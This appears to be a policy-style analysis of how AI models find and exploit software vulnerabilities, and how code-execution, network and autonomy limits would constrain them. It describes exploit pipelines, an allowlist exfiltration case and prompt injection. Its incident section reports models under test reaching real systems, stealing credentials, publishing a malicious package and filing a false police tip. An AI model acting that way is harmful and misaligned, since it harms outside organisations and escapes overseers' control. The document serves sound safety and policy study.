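| What values variables hold at a given point | 48% |
| Which functions run, and in what order | 26% |
| Which assignment supplies each value the program uses | 7% |

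The grading was strict, since one wrong item in a list made the whole answer wrong. But the researchers inspected 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and attributed 93% of them to real misunderstandings of what the program did.

The weaker scores matter less for finding bugs than for exploiting them. To find the FreeBSD flaw, a model has to show that the length can exceed 96, but it doesn't have to predict everything in the server's memory after a thousand requests. Whether the length can exceed 96 is a question about whether a property always holds, and models do best on questions of that kind, although the benchmark asks only about a fixed set of tests, which is easier than asking about every possible input. Exploits depend on exact values, so a model that gets a third of the intermediate values wrong would probably fail to write one without feedback.

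Better instructions also help models read code more accurately. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two patches to the same project would pass the same tests. In one pair, both patches shorten a year to two digits, and one does so with `format`, normally a built-in Python function. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and fails when it gets a number. Opus missed this under ordinary instructions but found it when a template required it to trace each call and cite evidence before concluding. The template raised accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78% to 89%, but took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 ordinary pairs, accuracy with the template reached 93%.

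The model could not run the projects, but it could run small scripts to check how Python behaves, so it did slightly more than read the code. Many of the remaining errors came from the model guessing what functions in outside libraries did from their names. Because a template like this is only text, a customer can paste it into any chat window.

### Which flaws reading finds

The longest practical record comes from curl, a data-transfer program that is part of many other products. In 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers, who has since worked for AISLE, tried several commercial AI scanners on it. His *Retrospective* describes them as products that claim to find flaws from source code alone. The project merged about 50 separate fixes from his first list of findings, according to *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), on the blog of curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. The other findings were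 false or too minor to fix.

ZeroPath (2025), which makes one of the scanners, counts 170 valid reports in curl, including typical C mistakes, logic errors and places where curl departs from a network protocol's published rules. By May 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) put the total from AI tools at two to three hundred fixes in eight to ten months. "Probably a dozen or more" were for confirmed vulnerabilities, so most of what these tools find is ordinary bugs. The total covers several tools and does not separate bugs found by reading code from those found by running it.

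Reading code is a good way to find departures from protocol rules, because a program can break those rules and still run normally. A flaw in FreeBSD's dhclient, which obtains a network address when a machine starts, is similar. The program saved text from the network to a file without neutralising the quotation marks in it. A malicious server on the same local network could therefore add its own settings to the file, and the machine would run commands from them after a restart. The flaw involves no memory error, so a sanitizer would not detect it. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, credits the find to AISLE's full system but does not say whether that system ran any code.

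The evidence for each of these flaws sits in a few places that fit into one request. It may be a copy with no length check, or a record that one function frees while another still uses it. Reading works less well when the evidence is scattered, or depends on exact arithmetic or unavailable code. Fort expects nano-analyzer would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system, along with many of its more complex logical bugs.

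It is harder to tell what the newest models can find by reading code alone, because most people now give them tools. PentesterLab (2026) reports that a program using a local model to go through a project file by file took under eight hours to find a way for logged-in users of myVesta, a server control panel, to run their own commands. PentesterLab does not say whether the program ran any code. Willison records an audit of Datasette, a tool for publishing databases, in which Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra helped to find some very subtle bugs. Willison also records a serious flaw in PHP that the security company Wiz found in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Wiz dates the discovery one day before the first confirmed attack on a test system, but neither case shows how much came from reading the code.

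### Who chooses the code

In a chat window, the user has to choose which code to submit, since nobody will paste in 35,000 files. A user who doesn't know where to look gets roughly what Semgrep got from whole files, and one who does, like Heelan, gets more. Through the API, a short program can submit every file, so the limit becomes how many false reports someone is willing to sort through. A cap on long autonomous runs would not apply to nano-analyzer, because each of its requests is brief and separate from the others.

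A public patch can show attackers which code to examine, much as Fort's eight models were given the right code already isolated. In August 2026, Willison relayed a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, that strangers were probing a related website for a flaw about ten minutes after the developers shared a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy's own coding agents could also find flaws from such slight hints. Claude Fable refused the task, and Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

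## What running the program adds

Reading code produces candidate vulnerabilities, many of which are not real. An agent that can also run the program can rule out the false ones, observe behaviour that depends on the software's build and configuration, and learn why its last proof of concept failed. A ban on code execution would prevent all three.

### Giving the model a debugger

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, made the early case for letting models run code. Glazunov and Brand (2024) objected to CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark on which language models had done badly. The benchmark gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to reply with only the input, without writing out any reasoning or testing the input first. Human researchers do not work that way, and Glazunov and Brand thought the format made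 the task unrealistically hard.

The Project Naptime system gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that could run the program and pause it at a chosen point. The test programs were built with AddressSanitizer, and a separate controller checked each success the model claimed. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, on the buffer-overflow tests, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory errors.

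Those figures overstate the tools' benefit, because Naptime also let the model reason and gave it up to 20 attempts. With 20 attempts at the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 on buffer overflows, far below the 1.00 it reached with tools. Some test programs in the harder set had an unintended and very easy way to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with the tools and 0.32 without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, barely improved on buffer overflows (0.21 against 0.19).

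Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, which found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in autumn 2024. Google Project Zero (2024) published parts of the agent's log. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a recent change to SQLite and a vague hypothesis about how the new code handled search conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it, but the test needed an add-on module that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the source for a built-in feature that would run the same code, found `generate_series`, and wrote a query around it. The query crashed SQLite, but in a different function from the one the agent had predicted.

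SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 for the hidden row identifier. The faulty function did not handle that value correctly. It computed a position of −2 in a short array and would have written there, before the array's first entry. According to Google Project Zero, the agent explained the bug much better after the crash than before it, so most of its theory came from the crash.

The same flaw shows how much can depend on how a program is built. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, had missed it because its version of SQLite left out `generate_series`. The agent's copy included extra developer checks that stopped the program just before the bad write. The released version would not have had those checks, and what the write would have damaged there depends on the compiler and its settings. Project Zero also tried to find the flaw with a fuzzer and failed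 after 150 hours of processor time, but the team still thought in 2024 that a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably do at least as well as its agent.

### The search with Mythos Preview

By April 2026, the model was much stronger and the tools around it were simpler. Carlini and colleagues ran their search with Mythos Preview, using Claude Code and a prompt that was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program.

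1. The researchers started a container with no connection to the internet or to other systems. It held the project's source code and a running copy of the project.
2. They had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug.
3. They started many agents in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the highest ratings. Giving each agent its own file kept them from finding the same bug hundreds of times.
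4. Each agent read code until it had a suspicion, then ran the project to test it. It could add debugging code or use a debugger, and it went back to reading if the suspicion turned out wrong. It finished with either a statement that it had found no bug or a report containing a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce the failure.
5. A final Mythos Preview agent received each report and had to say whether the bug was real and interesting. This removed bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

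About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The worst flaw they found was the 27-year-old error in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived, and they produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this error cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of what it cost to find.

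Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found flaws in the code for several video formats. One of them, a 16-year-old flaw, shows why it helps to combine reading the code with running it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. It initially fills the table with 65,535, meaning that no slice owns the block yet. But slice numbers can also reach 65,535. In a frame with that many slices, the decoder treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory.

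Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that alters videos at random would almost never produce a frame with 65,536. Fuzzers had missed the flaw for years. Someone reading the code can notice that the number has two meanings, but then has to build a video with that many slices in a frame to prove that it matters. An agent with a command line can write a script to make the video and test the decoder on it in the same run.

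Carlini and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and took full control of the program in ten cases. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, caused one crash at the third level and none above it. For closed-source software, the model reconstructed plausible source code from the shipped program and looked for flaws in that code. It then checked them against the original program, since a flaw might be a mistake in the reconstruction.

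None of these totals separates what the model found by reading code from what it found by running it. They do show that the full procedure requires no equipment beyond a coding agent, a container and access to a model of this strength.

### Why a sanitizer settles the question for memory flaws

AddressSanitizer surrounds each buffer with forbidden bytes and keeps freed memory out of use for a while. If the program copies past the end of a buffer or reads freed memory, it stops and reports the line responsible. The report appears only after the program has attempted a forbidden access, so a model can't cause one just by inventing a length check or misunderstanding a function.

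In an early large test of this, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and had Opus 4.6 go through nearly 6,000 of the browser's C++ files. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, which three Anthropic researchers checked in turn. By the time they had filed that report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each item by hand. Anthropic sent 112 reports, all of which were true positives, according to Carlini and colleagues.

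"True positive" here means a real bug, not necessarily a vulnerability. Anthropic counts 22 vulnerabilities from the project, 14 of them high-severity, so only about one report in five described a flaw that mattered for security. By contrast, when someone scanned FreeBSD files with a small model and no code execution, only one of the 30 surviving reports described a real defect. The gap comes partly from Anthropic's stronger model, but its reports also came with an input that anyone could run.

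In early trials, Mozilla had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 look for flaws by reading high-risk code, but this produced too many false positives to use on a large scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement since then to better models and to harnesses that write and run test cases, without saying how much each contributed. Mozilla gave each virtual machine one file to search and told the agent, in essence, that the file contained a bug and that it should find it and build a test case. With Mythos Preview, this led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150.

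In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead puts the false positives at fewer than 15 in total. Most occurred because the agent had changed something that an attacker could not, such as turning on a setting meant for testing, and so caused a real but irrelevant crash. The sanitizer therefore needs to be combined with rules about what the agent may change. When Mozilla's agents look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, they may rewrite only the Firefox source code that runs inside it, because the scenario assumes that an attacker already controls that part.

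Running the browser also showed which ideas did not work. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with objects that privileged JavaScript code relies on, and Mozilla had responded by freezing those objects. Mozilla's logs show that the agent tried this route many times and failed. A model that could only read the code might have noticed that the objects were frozen, or it might have sent Mozilla another plausible but incorrect report.

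A sanitizer error is much stronger evidence that a bug exists than a clean run is that it doesn't. The input may never have reached the faulty line, or the bug may appear only when two operations happen at nearly the same instant, as with the logoff flaw that Heelan found in Linux without running anything. Someone who discards every candidate that fails to crash will therefore discard some real bugs. That is reasonable for someone with thousands of candidates, but less so for a defender responsible for a particular program.

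A crash also doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, and it generally doesn't build an exploit to check. That is enough for a defender, who can just fix the bug, but an attacker still has to get past the browser's other defences. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans on the Linux kernel and found many memory errors that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Mythos Preview could not turn any of them into a working remote attack.

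### Flaws that never crash

A logic flaw is a gap between what the code does and what its designers meant it to do. Mythos Preview found login pages that let people in without a password and ways for strangers to make themselves administrators. Sanitizers don't detect these flaws, and Carlini and colleagues say they lose the near-perfect check they have for memory errors.

For example, one of the Firefox bugs let a part of the browser that handles web pages, and that an attacker might control, send a wallpaper image to the privileged part to decode. Nothing goes wrong when this happens, but if the image decoder has some other flaw, the attacker can reach it from inside the sandbox. To see the problem, someone has to know which parts of the browser should trust which others.

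Running the program still helps with many logic flaws, but someone has to build a check for each kind. To test for a login bypass, an agent can start a copy of the site and try to get in without a valid login. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that forges the certificates websites use to prove their identity. If the library accepts a forged certificate, that is strong evidence that the flaw is real.

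In other cases, whether a report is correct depends on what the software is supposed to do, which running it cannot establish. In May 2026, curl's developers received an analysis of their code that someone else had run for them using Mythos Preview. The model had checked its candidates only by rereading the source, and it listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reports that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. Running curl would probably not have exposed these three errors, because it would have behaved as the model described.

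### How many candidates survive a test

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) measures how many suspected flaws found by reading code are ruled out by running it. The researchers took 1,355 short Python files from three collections of risky or vulnerable code and discarded those that two conventional scanners flagged. GPT-5.4-nano then read the remaining 654 files five times each, and the researchers kept any suspected flaw that came up in at least three readings, which left 394 candidates. A second agent, using the same model, wrote tests for each candidate and ran them in a container without network access.

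The tests confirmed 120 candidates, or 30%, and partly confirmed another 20. They failed to trigger 208, and 46 could not be judged under the test conditions. A failed test does not prove that a flaw is absent, so 30% is closer to a lower bound on the model's precision than to an estimate of it. The results varied greatly by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Candidates from reading | Confirmed by running |
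|---|---|---|
| Using up memory or processor time | 49 | 27 |
| Random-number generator unsuitable for security | 15 | 15 |
| Values that are not random enough | 14 | 14 |
| Password hashing that is too fast | 14 | 9 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 35 | 7 |

The perfect scores for randomness flaws overstate what running the program added. As Pourleyli and colleagues point out, the test for these flaws often only shows that the program uses an ordinary random-number generator, which the first agent had already read in the code. Running the program added most for file access, where the model suspected 35 flaws and could demonstrate 7. Code injection flaws are usually more serious than either, but none of the suspected cases was confirmed.

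The share of candidates that tests confirmed also varied by collection. Four-fifths of the candidates came from one set of deliberately risky programs, where tests confirmed 34%. In the only hand-curated set, tests confirmed 2 of 37 (5%). These results come from a small model working on small files, so the percentages would not carry over to Mythos Preview working on an operating system.

Testing used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as reading, and took 18 hours, compared with 10.5 for reading. It involved 1,304 runs in the container, far more than a chat user would want to do by hand.

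### XBOW's test with and without a running site

XBOW, a security company that sells automated attack tests of live websites, had early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW tests its agents on open-source web applications, frozen at versions with vulnerabilities that people have already found. An agent gets 80 actions, each of which may be a shell or Python script. It passes only if it finds an exploit that XBOW's system validates.

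Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the application's source code. Both models could interact with a running site in each comparison, so the figures are little evidence of how much running the program helps. They do suggest that Mythos Preview, the newer model, gets more out of source code.

XBOW then measured the effect of removing the live site or the source code. Because of how XBOW collects its test cases, every vulnerability in the set is visible in the source code, so a good enough reader could find them all. Yet removing the live site lowered the results more than removing the source code did. Mythos Preview's results fell greatly without the live site, and the other models' results fell even more.

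In XBOW's test, a model that identifies the faulty line and explains it correctly but gets one detail of the attack wrong fails, just as a model that found nothing does. The test measures finding a flaw, confirming it and beginning to exploit it together, and the later stages depend most on trying things out. The result is therefore good evidence that a model without a running target produces fewer working attacks, but weak evidence that it finds fewer flaws.

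XBOW also has a commercial interest in showing that live access helps. Ziegler calls live access the company's value proposition and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. However, XBOW's test cases probably understate the value of live access, because they contain only flaws that show in the application's code. Many vulnerabilities on real sites come from configuration or from unsafe use of a safe library.

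Summaries of the evaluation can mislead. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reports that the model did well when given both the live site and the source code, but "not so well against the source code alone". Yet the same article lists source-code audits as the model's great strength, as Ziegler does. These claims can both be true because XBOW's benchmark requires a validated attack, whereas an audit only has to list suspected flaws.

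The sites in this test were copies of open-source applications, which an agent could install and run in its own sandbox. For such software, a ban on code execution would leave the agent without a running copy to attack, even if it kept its network connection.

### Correcting a failed proof of concept

A vulnerability hunter who knows which line of code is flawed may still need many attempts to write an input that reaches it. The program has to accept the file, recognise its format and follow one particular path out of thousands. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) studied this step on 203 known flaws in ten C and C++ projects. The agent received the source code, the location of the flaw and a conventional analysis tool's report on how the program could reach it. It then wrote an input, which a test environment ran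 on a copy of the program built with a sanitizer. If nothing crashed, the agent received the running time and a coverage report showing how much of each function the program had executed.

One flaw was in a tool that translates machine code for many kinds of processor into readable form. The agent was trying to reach the code for a chip called the TIC30, but its inputs carried the identifier of a related chip, so the program sent them to a different file. The coverage report showed that the intended code had never run, which the absence of a crash alone would not have revealed. The agent corrected the identifier, and the next version worked. In another case, the report showed that the program had executed only 10% of a parsing function. The agent concluded that parsing had stopped early and traced the problem to a misplaced zero in its file.

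With DeepSeek V3.2, the full system produced a working proof of concept for 130 of the 203 flaws. An agent using GPT-5 produced one for 56, even though it also had a written description of each flaw and a record of where the program crashes. When Desai and colleagues switched off the run-time feedback, successes fell by about 42% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 25% with the older V3.1. The conventional analysis, which does not run the program, contributed about as much as the feedback.

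These drops probably understate the effect of a real ban. The experiment removed the feedback component, but the agent's workspace, with its command line and Python, was a separate part of the system. A harness that blocked all code execution would remove those tools too.

The feedback also encouraged the agent to reach as much code as possible near the known flaw, and 32 of its inputs crashed even the repaired version of the program. Either the repair was incomplete or, as with SQLite, the agent had found a different flaw while trying to demonstrate the known one.

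Writing exploits takes even more attempts, and being able to run code does not guarantee success. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the Firefox bugs into exploits, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice, in a test version of the browser without its sandbox. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

It is unclear whether a ban on execution would have a larger or smaller effect as models improve. GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from Naptime's tools than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and the stronger DeepSeek model lost more when its feedback was removed. But in XBOW's tests, the strongest model did best without a live site, because it could work out more from the source and had less need to try things. If later models follow this pattern, a ban would delay each generation a little less than the one before.

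## What network access contributes

Cutting a coding agent off from the network limits it much less than stopping it from running programs. An agent uses a network in three ways. Before the work starts, it fetches source code and packages, the ready-made components that a project needs. During the work, it may look up documentation or the meaning of an error message. It may also contact other people's systems, either for legitimate purposes, such as reading a weather forecast, or to attack them. Finding a flaw in software that anyone can download usually requires network access only to fetch the code and packages, which can be done before the agent starts.

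### Software that is already in hand

A model running in a container with no internet connection can find software flaws, as the searches with Mythos Preview showed. The same approach works for closed-source software, because a customer can copy the program into a sandbox without having its source code. Carlini and colleagues also did this part of their work offline, and followed the rules of the software makers' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

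Anthropic also relies on offline tests to measure how dangerous a new model is. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its tests include CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks of how well models find new vulnerabilities, and most of its cyber tests run without an internet connection. If isolation hid much of a model's ability to find flaws, Anthropic would underestimate the danger and have good reason to connect the tests to the internet. The company accepts that internet access makes some tests more realistic, and wants a wider discussion of how to weigh that against the risks.

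Looking things up online while searching for vulnerabilities seems to matter less than one might expect, although the evidence is indirect. The OpenBSD flaw is in code for acknowledging separate parts of a transmission, a feature proposed in 1996. Finding the flaw requires knowing how those acknowledgements work. Mythos Preview could not look this up, so it presumably knew it from training or worked it out from the code. For a newer or more obscure protocol, the user can save the specification in the project folder beforehand. A web search also can't find a description of a flaw that nobody has reported.

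Network access is more useful for flaws that have just become public. An agent that can watch a project's repository can start analyzing a patch within minutes after it appears, which is about how long strangers took to begin probing the OCaml website. An agent without network access has to wait for someone to supply the patch, but a short script on the user's computer can supply it instead.

Web search also exposes the model to prompt injection, as Anthropic points out in its account of how it contains Claude. Turning search off protects the user from that, but it does little to slow a bug hunter who already has the code.

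### A live target without the internet

A limit on network access can be less strict than it sounds, because an agent can still test a web server on its own machine. A web server waits for requests at a numbered address, and the address 127.0.0.1 always leads back to the same computer. An agent can therefore start a copy of the server in its sandbox, send it thousands of malformed requests and read the error log without any traffic leaving the machine. If a test needs two computers, the user can set up two virtual machines and connect them privately.

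Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws without an internet connection, although an attacker would exploit either one over the internet. It also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' virtual machines apart. The model could not turn that error into a working exploit, but the attacker's virtual machine and the victim share one physical computer, so an internet connection would not obviously have helped.

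Many of Anthropic's cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The network can be private, so the model can practise finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw without touching real systems.

A provider that blocks internet access but still lets its agent run programs leaves the agent with a sanitizer, a debugger and a live target. To remove these, the provider would also have to ban code execution.

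### Services that run on someone else's machines

Some software runs only on its owner's servers. A bank's customers, for example, can use its website but cannot download the code behind it. A tester without that code has to send requests and infer from the replies what the server is doing. This requires a connection, so a network ban does prevent this kind of discovery.

How much restricting network access prevents depends on how well models do without the source code. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of testing by 11 specialists at Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning. They found the model far more powerful when it could read the full source. Tenable calls this the defender's advantage because an outside attacker lacks the code. That is a fair point about private code such as a bank's, but not about FreeBSD or curl, whose source anyone can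 read. Tenable also gives no figures for the comparison, whereas XBOW measured working attacks and found that its agents did worse without the live site than without the source.

A live system can also have weaknesses that do not appear in any source code, such as a guessable password or a debugging page that an administrator forgot to close. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, they used basic weaknesses like these and found no complex vulnerabilities. In one case, network access allowed the model to scan about 9,000 targets before it got into one, which is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw in a well-tested program.

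Limiting network access blocks the search for a forgotten debugging page, which endangers one organisation, but barely hinders the search for a flaw in an operating system's file sharing, which endangers everyone who has that feature turned on.

Using a flaw against a victim also requires a network connection, but it does not have to be the agent's. Someone who developed an exploit in a hosted agent could save it and run it from a laptop, where the provider's network rules would not apply. Restricting the agent's network access hinders an attacker more when the attack depends on the target's replies, as it does with an unfamiliar service. The user then has to copy each request and reply between the agent and the target, which is as tedious as manually running the tests a chat model suggests.

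### What an allowlist permits

Most providers offer partial internet access through an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. The sandbox blocks all others.

A simple allowlist checks where a request is going but not what the request will do there. Anthropic learned this when the outside researcher got Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to someone else's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own API, which was on the allowlist, so the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to treat each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach through that address.

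An allowlist is unlikely to slow bug hunting much. Allowing GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, gives access to the source of a large share of the world's open-source software, including old versions and recent patches. Allowing a package site gives access to compilers, fuzzers and debuggers. Claude Code on the web allows both by default, so its trusted list already covers most of what a search of open-source code requires. To hinder such a search, Anthropic would have to remove the sites that programmers need most, and a user could still upload code obtained elsewhere.

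An allowlist is much better at keeping an agent away from other people's systems. An agent that can reach only a few dozen approved sites cannot scan 9,000 others. It can still misuse the approved sites, because many of them accept uploads as well as provide downloads. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Programmers who want an agent to install Python packages don't usually want it to publish them, but an allowlist entry that names only the registry's address may permit both. Codex cloud's option to allow only requests that normally fetch data partly addresses this by limiting what the agent can do at each address.

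### When models under test reached real systems

Tests that went wrong provide the clearest evidence of what network limits prevent. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, all disclosed cases in which a model had acted on systems outside its test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises the institute's case, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

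| Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran the test | Was internet access intended? | What the model did outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | No | Reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 30 July | Anthropic, with an outside partner | No | Broke into the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
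| 9 September | Anthropic, with the same partner | No | Broke into outside systems in January, a case the July review had missed |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Yes, at least in some cases | Submitted forms on real websites, among other things |

Anthropic's first three cases came from a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model obtained passwords, other credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. None of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, apart from the January case.

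In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought this was too generous to the models, which it said had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the flag. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Blocking network access protects outsiders whether the model is confused, careless or following a malicious user's instructions.

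These cases probably overstate the danger from an ordinary coding agent, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. OpenAI's case is still a reason for concern, because the models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. A network limit can fail if the software that enforces it has flaws.

At the end of August, Anthropic set out new rules for itself and for outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Cyber tests now run without internet access by default, and the only outside connection is to the model's own API. Testers must check the isolation before every evaluation, and Anthropic considers requests for internet access case by case. Testers should also now instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, because that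 statement may turn out to be false.

The October cases were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates their real-world impact as minimal, though some involved websites run by US government agencies. In one October case, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Claude exploited no vulnerability and needed no hacking skill to submit the tip.

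*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) says the suspension covers all of them and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The suspension prevents Anthropic from testing how Claude behaves on live websites, where the police and other outsiders had borne the consequences. But it should make little difference to tests of how well Claude finds software flaws, since most of Anthropic's cyber tests were already offline.

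## Limits on long and unattended runs

Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine. They left it working overnight and, as Carlini and colleagues report, woke up to a complete working exploit. Limits on autonomy aim to prevent this, and a company could impose four different ones:

- A cap per run stops an agent after a set time, number of actions or number of tokens. The user can then start another run.
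- A cap on total use restricts how much one account can spend in a day or a month, however the user divides up the work.
- A cap on parallel agents restricts how many runs an account can have going at once.
- Required approval makes the agent wait for a person before it acts.

People often treat these as one limit, but they affect a bug hunt very differently.

### Searches that split into short runs

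A search for vulnerabilities can usually be split among many agents, because an agent examining one file seldom needs to know what the others found. The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, so the average run cost about $20. A cap of $50 per run would not have stopped the run that found the worst flaw, because that run cost less than $50. With a lower cap, the user could give each agent a smaller piece of code. This fails when the evidence for a flaw is spread over several files and the agent runs out of time while following it.

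The $20 average is per attempt, and most attempts did not find a serious flaw. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500, and most were less serious than the worst one. Costs also varied between runs. The successful run may have cost more than twice the average, in which case a $20 cap would have ended it too early.

A cap on total use is harder to evade by splitting the work. At $1,000 a month, the OpenBSD search would take one account 20 months to fund, whether it was split into a thousand short runs or ten long ones. Someone with 20 accounts could finish in a month, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks who opens an account.

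There is some reason to think total use is the right thing to ration. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan expects a group's ability to develop exploits to depend on how many tokens it can process over time, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. Heelan also cites OpenAI's experience with Aardvark, its bug-hunting agent, which found more and better bugs as it used more tokens.

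A cap on parallel agents slows a search but doesn't reduce the total number of runs. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs takes an hour. With no cap, they could all finish within an hour. Ten at a time would take about four days, and one at a time would take about six weeks. An attacker looking for a flaw that has been in OpenBSD for 27 years can probably wait six weeks, although a defender might find it first. An attacker trying to exploit a newly patched flaw before users install the patch has less time but needs only a few runs, because the patch shows where to look.

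### Work that has to be done in order

Exploit development does not split up among agents in the same way. An agent has to gain some control over a program's memory before it can work out how to use that control, so if a thousand agents each attempted a different step, most would have nothing to build on.

In Heelan's experiment, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 tried to exploit a previously unknown flaw, found by an Opus 4.5 agent, in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, and gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two, usually in less than an hour.

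The hardest scenario took longer. GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk from a version of QuickJS that Heelan had stripped of all its file-handling functions. The usual technique for chaining pieces of existing code was blocked, and a sandbox prevented the agent from starting a command line. The agent eventually chained seven function calls through the code that a program runs when it exits. The run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents Heelan was running in parallel.

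A one-hour cap would therefore not have prevented most of Heelan's results, but it would have interrupted the hardest one. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so browser exploits may need longer runs, in which case a cap would have more effect.

But a new agent can continue from where an interrupted run stopped. The first agent can save its unfinished exploit and notes on what it has tried, and the user can give both to the new one. Coding agents already do something similar when they replace a long history with a summary. Some detail gets lost each time, so a cap per run would still set the attacker back, but much less than losing all the interrupted work would.

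Attacks on a real network are harder to restart. When an agent can work on a problem offline, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, Heelan argues, but when it has to search inside the victim's systems, one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Because an attacker cannot keep starting over on one company's network, Heelan thinks the QuickJS results are weaker evidence about this kind of work.

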